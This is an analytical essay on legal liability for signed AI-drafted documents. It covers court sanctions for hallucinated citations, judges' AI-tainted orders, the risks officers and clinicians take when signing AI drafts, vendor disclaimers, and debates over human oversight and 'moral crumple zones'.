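Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 116 cases when the programmer Willison (2025) checked in May 2025. By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

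Some entries record a warning rather than a punishment. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 158 list a sum of money (the median is $3,000) and 116 record a professional sanction.

| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Invented cases, then misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Fake cases removed, but the legal claims resting on them left in | $110,204 |
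| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | False quotations, then evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | AI errors, with the use of AI not disclosed when correcting them | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The most severe penalties tend to involve more than an unchecked draft. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases, neglecting clients and committing other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

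A lawyer's response when asked about errors can affect the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court asked Heather Hersh, the only lawyer who had signed the brief, about 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements in it. Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The judges searched the free case summaries she named and couldn't find the quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that Hersh had checked none of it. They said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

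Clients can suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because a lawyer had filed false citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI.

### Two judges who withdrew their orders

Judges sign documents that others draft, but Rule 11 doesn't apply to them. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders that contained AI errors. The Mississippi order named people who weren't parties, misquoted a statute and cited sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. The New Jersey order contained invented quotations, some attributed to the defendants.

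Lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors, and both judges removed their orders from the public record. In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them, the judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025), the New Jersey judge, said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his office. Wingate (2025), the Mississippi judge, said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and he blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Each said that an early draft had gone out before his staff reviewed it. Both judges had signed the rulings, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but neither explained in his letter how he came to sign an unreviewed draft.

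The judges chose different remedies. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and tightened his review process. *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. The ban's more immediate weakness is that Neals had already given his staff the same ban orally, and the intern ignored it.

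Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and requires staff to print and attach each cited case. Printing is a better check because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. But a printed case may not support the sentence that cites it, and printing cases wouldn't have exposed the imaginary declarations, which were supposedly in the court's file.

The federal courts as a whole have changed less. Their July 2025 interim guidance permits experiments with AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose that use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

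Both judges said they had dealt with the staff member's conduct, but neither mentioned any penalty for himself. Grassley pointed out that a lawyer can't excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal.

### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

The number of known cases is still rising. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 12, 2026. Elrod said the problem is "getting worse—not better". Rodriguez (2026) reviewed Rule 11 decisions for a Berkeley law journal, found the sanctions inconsistent, and concluded that they had failed to deter lawyers.

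The count alone can't settle this, because lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs this year as last, the share containing invented material could have fallen while the number of cases rose. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file, or what the count would have been without sanctions.

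Individual cases are more discouraging. Another federal judge had found in 2025 that Hersh acted recklessly but had not fined her. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated legal authorities came after the defendant was on notice of the problem. In June 2026 a Mississippi court found that lawyers on both sides of a dispute had cited invented cases, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*.

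A fine gives a busy lawyer only a weak reason to check citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, checking them costs $500. If a lawyer who doesn't check has a one in 50 chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $60. The risk of damage to their career is a stronger reason. Calvert reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) that a Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in his court, partly because a Wyoming judge had sanctioned the lawyer the year before over eight invented cases.

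The errors have also changed. Elrod noted that false quotations from real cases are now common, and these are harder to spot than cases that don't exist. Lawyers may have started checking that a case exists without reading it, or the software may now invent fewer cases.

### What an officer risks

An officer who signs a false report can face discipline from his department and lose his credibility as a witness. If prosecutors won't call him to testify because he is on a list of unreliable witnesses, such as King County's, he is of limited use to a police department. Even a mistake in the draft may raise doubts about his honesty if he declared that he had "reviewed the report in detail" and the logs show he didn't.

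A person arrested or searched because of a false sworn statement can also sue the officer under federal civil rights law. As in a challenge to the warrant itself, the person must show that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth.

A signer who vouches for facts can lose legal protection. In *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997), a King County prosecutor had sworn to the facts supporting an arrest warrant, and two of them were wrong. The Supreme Court held that she was immune from a lawsuit over preparing the charges, but not over swearing to the facts, because any witness could have done that.

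Even when such a lawsuit succeeds, the officer hardly ever pays. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in police civil rights cases in the places she studied. The threat of damages should therefore concern the city more than the officer, and the city also decides which of Draft One's safeguards to turn on.

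### What a clinician risks

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused harm. If a doctor signs a note that omits a penicillin allergy, and a colleague relies on it and prescribes penicillin, the patient may have a claim against the signer, and perhaps against the colleague for not asking. If nobody prescribes the drug, the patient has no claim, although the signer was just as careless. Most errors in notes will therefore never lead to a malpractice claim against the signer.

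A doctor who signs an incorrect note can be liable for false billing even if no patient is harmed. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knowingly submits a false claim to a federal programme such as Medicare can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. What a doctor can charge for an office visit depends partly on how many problems she dealt with and which records she reviewed. If the draft wrongly lists another hospital's records among those she reviewed, the note could support too large a bill. Overlooking that error once is probably an innocent mistake, but if a log records that she signed hundreds of notes within two seconds of opening them, that would look much more like recklessness. The hospital that sent the bills could be liable too.

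### Is the clinician the cheapest person to prevent the error?

One argument for holding the doctor responsible comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. On this view, that person is the doctor, because she was in the room, knows the patient and can read a 500-word note in two minutes, while nobody at the software company knows whether the patient takes 15 mg or 50 mg.

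At UC Davis, about one draft in 19 had a potentially dangerous error. At two minutes a note, doctors would spend about 38 minutes reading for each such error they came across. If they noticed only 35% of these errors, as in the better results from Biro's simulation, they would spend about 108 minutes for each one they caught.

Vendors can correct recurring errors better than the people who sign the records. In Fox's audit, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. A vendor could fix that once for all its customers; otherwise, thousands of doctors would have to keep deleting the same sentence.

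Hospitals also affect how well a doctor can review her notes, because they decide how many patients she sees, which scribe she uses and how long the recording is kept. If a hospital deletes the audio an hour after the visit and the doctor signs that evening, she has lost the easiest way to check a doubtful dose. Calabresi's test therefore supports holding the doctor responsible only for errors she could readily have caught. American law already places some responsibility on hospitals, which are generally liable for their employees' negligence.

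### What the vendors' contracts disclaim

Software companies mostly leave the risk with the customer. Axon's standard customer agreement has provided its software "as is", without a warranty, and capped the company's liability for a service at roughly what the customer paid for it in the previous year. OpenAI's terms have required individual users to evaluate the accuracy of ChatGPT's output, with human review where appropriate. Amazon tells HealthScribe customers to have trained medical professionals review its notes before anyone uses them in patient care.

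Vendors have a fair reason for these terms. A company charging a modest subscription can't insure every arrest or prescription that follows from its text, and it can't control whether the customer reads that text. But the terms also let a vendor sell software on the time it saves while relying, in the contract, on the customer to take time to check the output.

Paying for a specialist product doesn't transfer the duty either. A 2025 study cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. According to Vaquill, when a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted using one of them, the court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

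These contracts bind the customer but not the patient or suspect, who never agreed to them. Courts have largely not tested whether an outsider can recover damages from the maker of a language model. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* points to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* as a case that may show whether liability can extend from lawyers to the developers of their tools.

### Does the signer take the blame for the system?

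In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this worry after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misread a panel they hadn't designed. An officer who isn't allowed to open the video and can check the draft only against a faulty transcript is in a similar position.

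Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them and that the policies can do harm by making flawed tools seem safe. Green would instead require an agency to show that a tool is appropriate, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. A police department following his approach would have to test how many errors its officers catch before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

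The best reply is that somebody has to be available to answer questions. Justice Marshall, who dissented from Scalia's ruling, wrote that an individual signature identifies "one person who can answer questions about the papers", perhaps years after the filing. A court can't cross-examine a language model, and a vendor's engineer knows nothing about the arrest. If the officer, the department and the vendor shared responsibility, each could blame the others. Scalia also argued that a signer who knows the punishment will fall on him alone has more reason to take care.

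The sanctions record supports the first half of this reply better than the second, because a signature usually gives the court someone to hold responsible but much less often provides information that would help a vendor fix the fault. Because Hersh had signed the brief, the judges knew whom to question, and on the second attempt she admitted using AI. But they never established which product had produced the false quotations. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

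Lawyers have about as much reason to check as any signer could. They choose their own tools, can look up a citation in minutes and face opponents who want to find their mistakes, yet errors have continued. Officers and doctors have less control over the software, and no opponent reads most of their records, so the threat of liability will probably do less to make them careful.

Elish's account doesn't fit most of the lawyers, because they had the control her operators lacked. Courts also sometimes consider a signer's position. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in violation over AI-invented authorities but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

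Green's objection is stronger. In 2024 Hersh's appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing duties were enough. Two years later it sanctioned her and described a growing problem. The rejected rule might not have helped, because it would have given lawyers another statement to sign without checking.

Marshall thought a court could hold both the signer and the institution responsible. He argued that a lawyer might take more care if both she and her firm could be penalized for a mistake, and the 1993 amendment largely adopted his position on firms. A hospital could apply the same idea by keeping the doctor answerable for her note and signing a contract with the scribe's vendor under which the hospital and the vendor each pay for the errors they were best placed to prevent.
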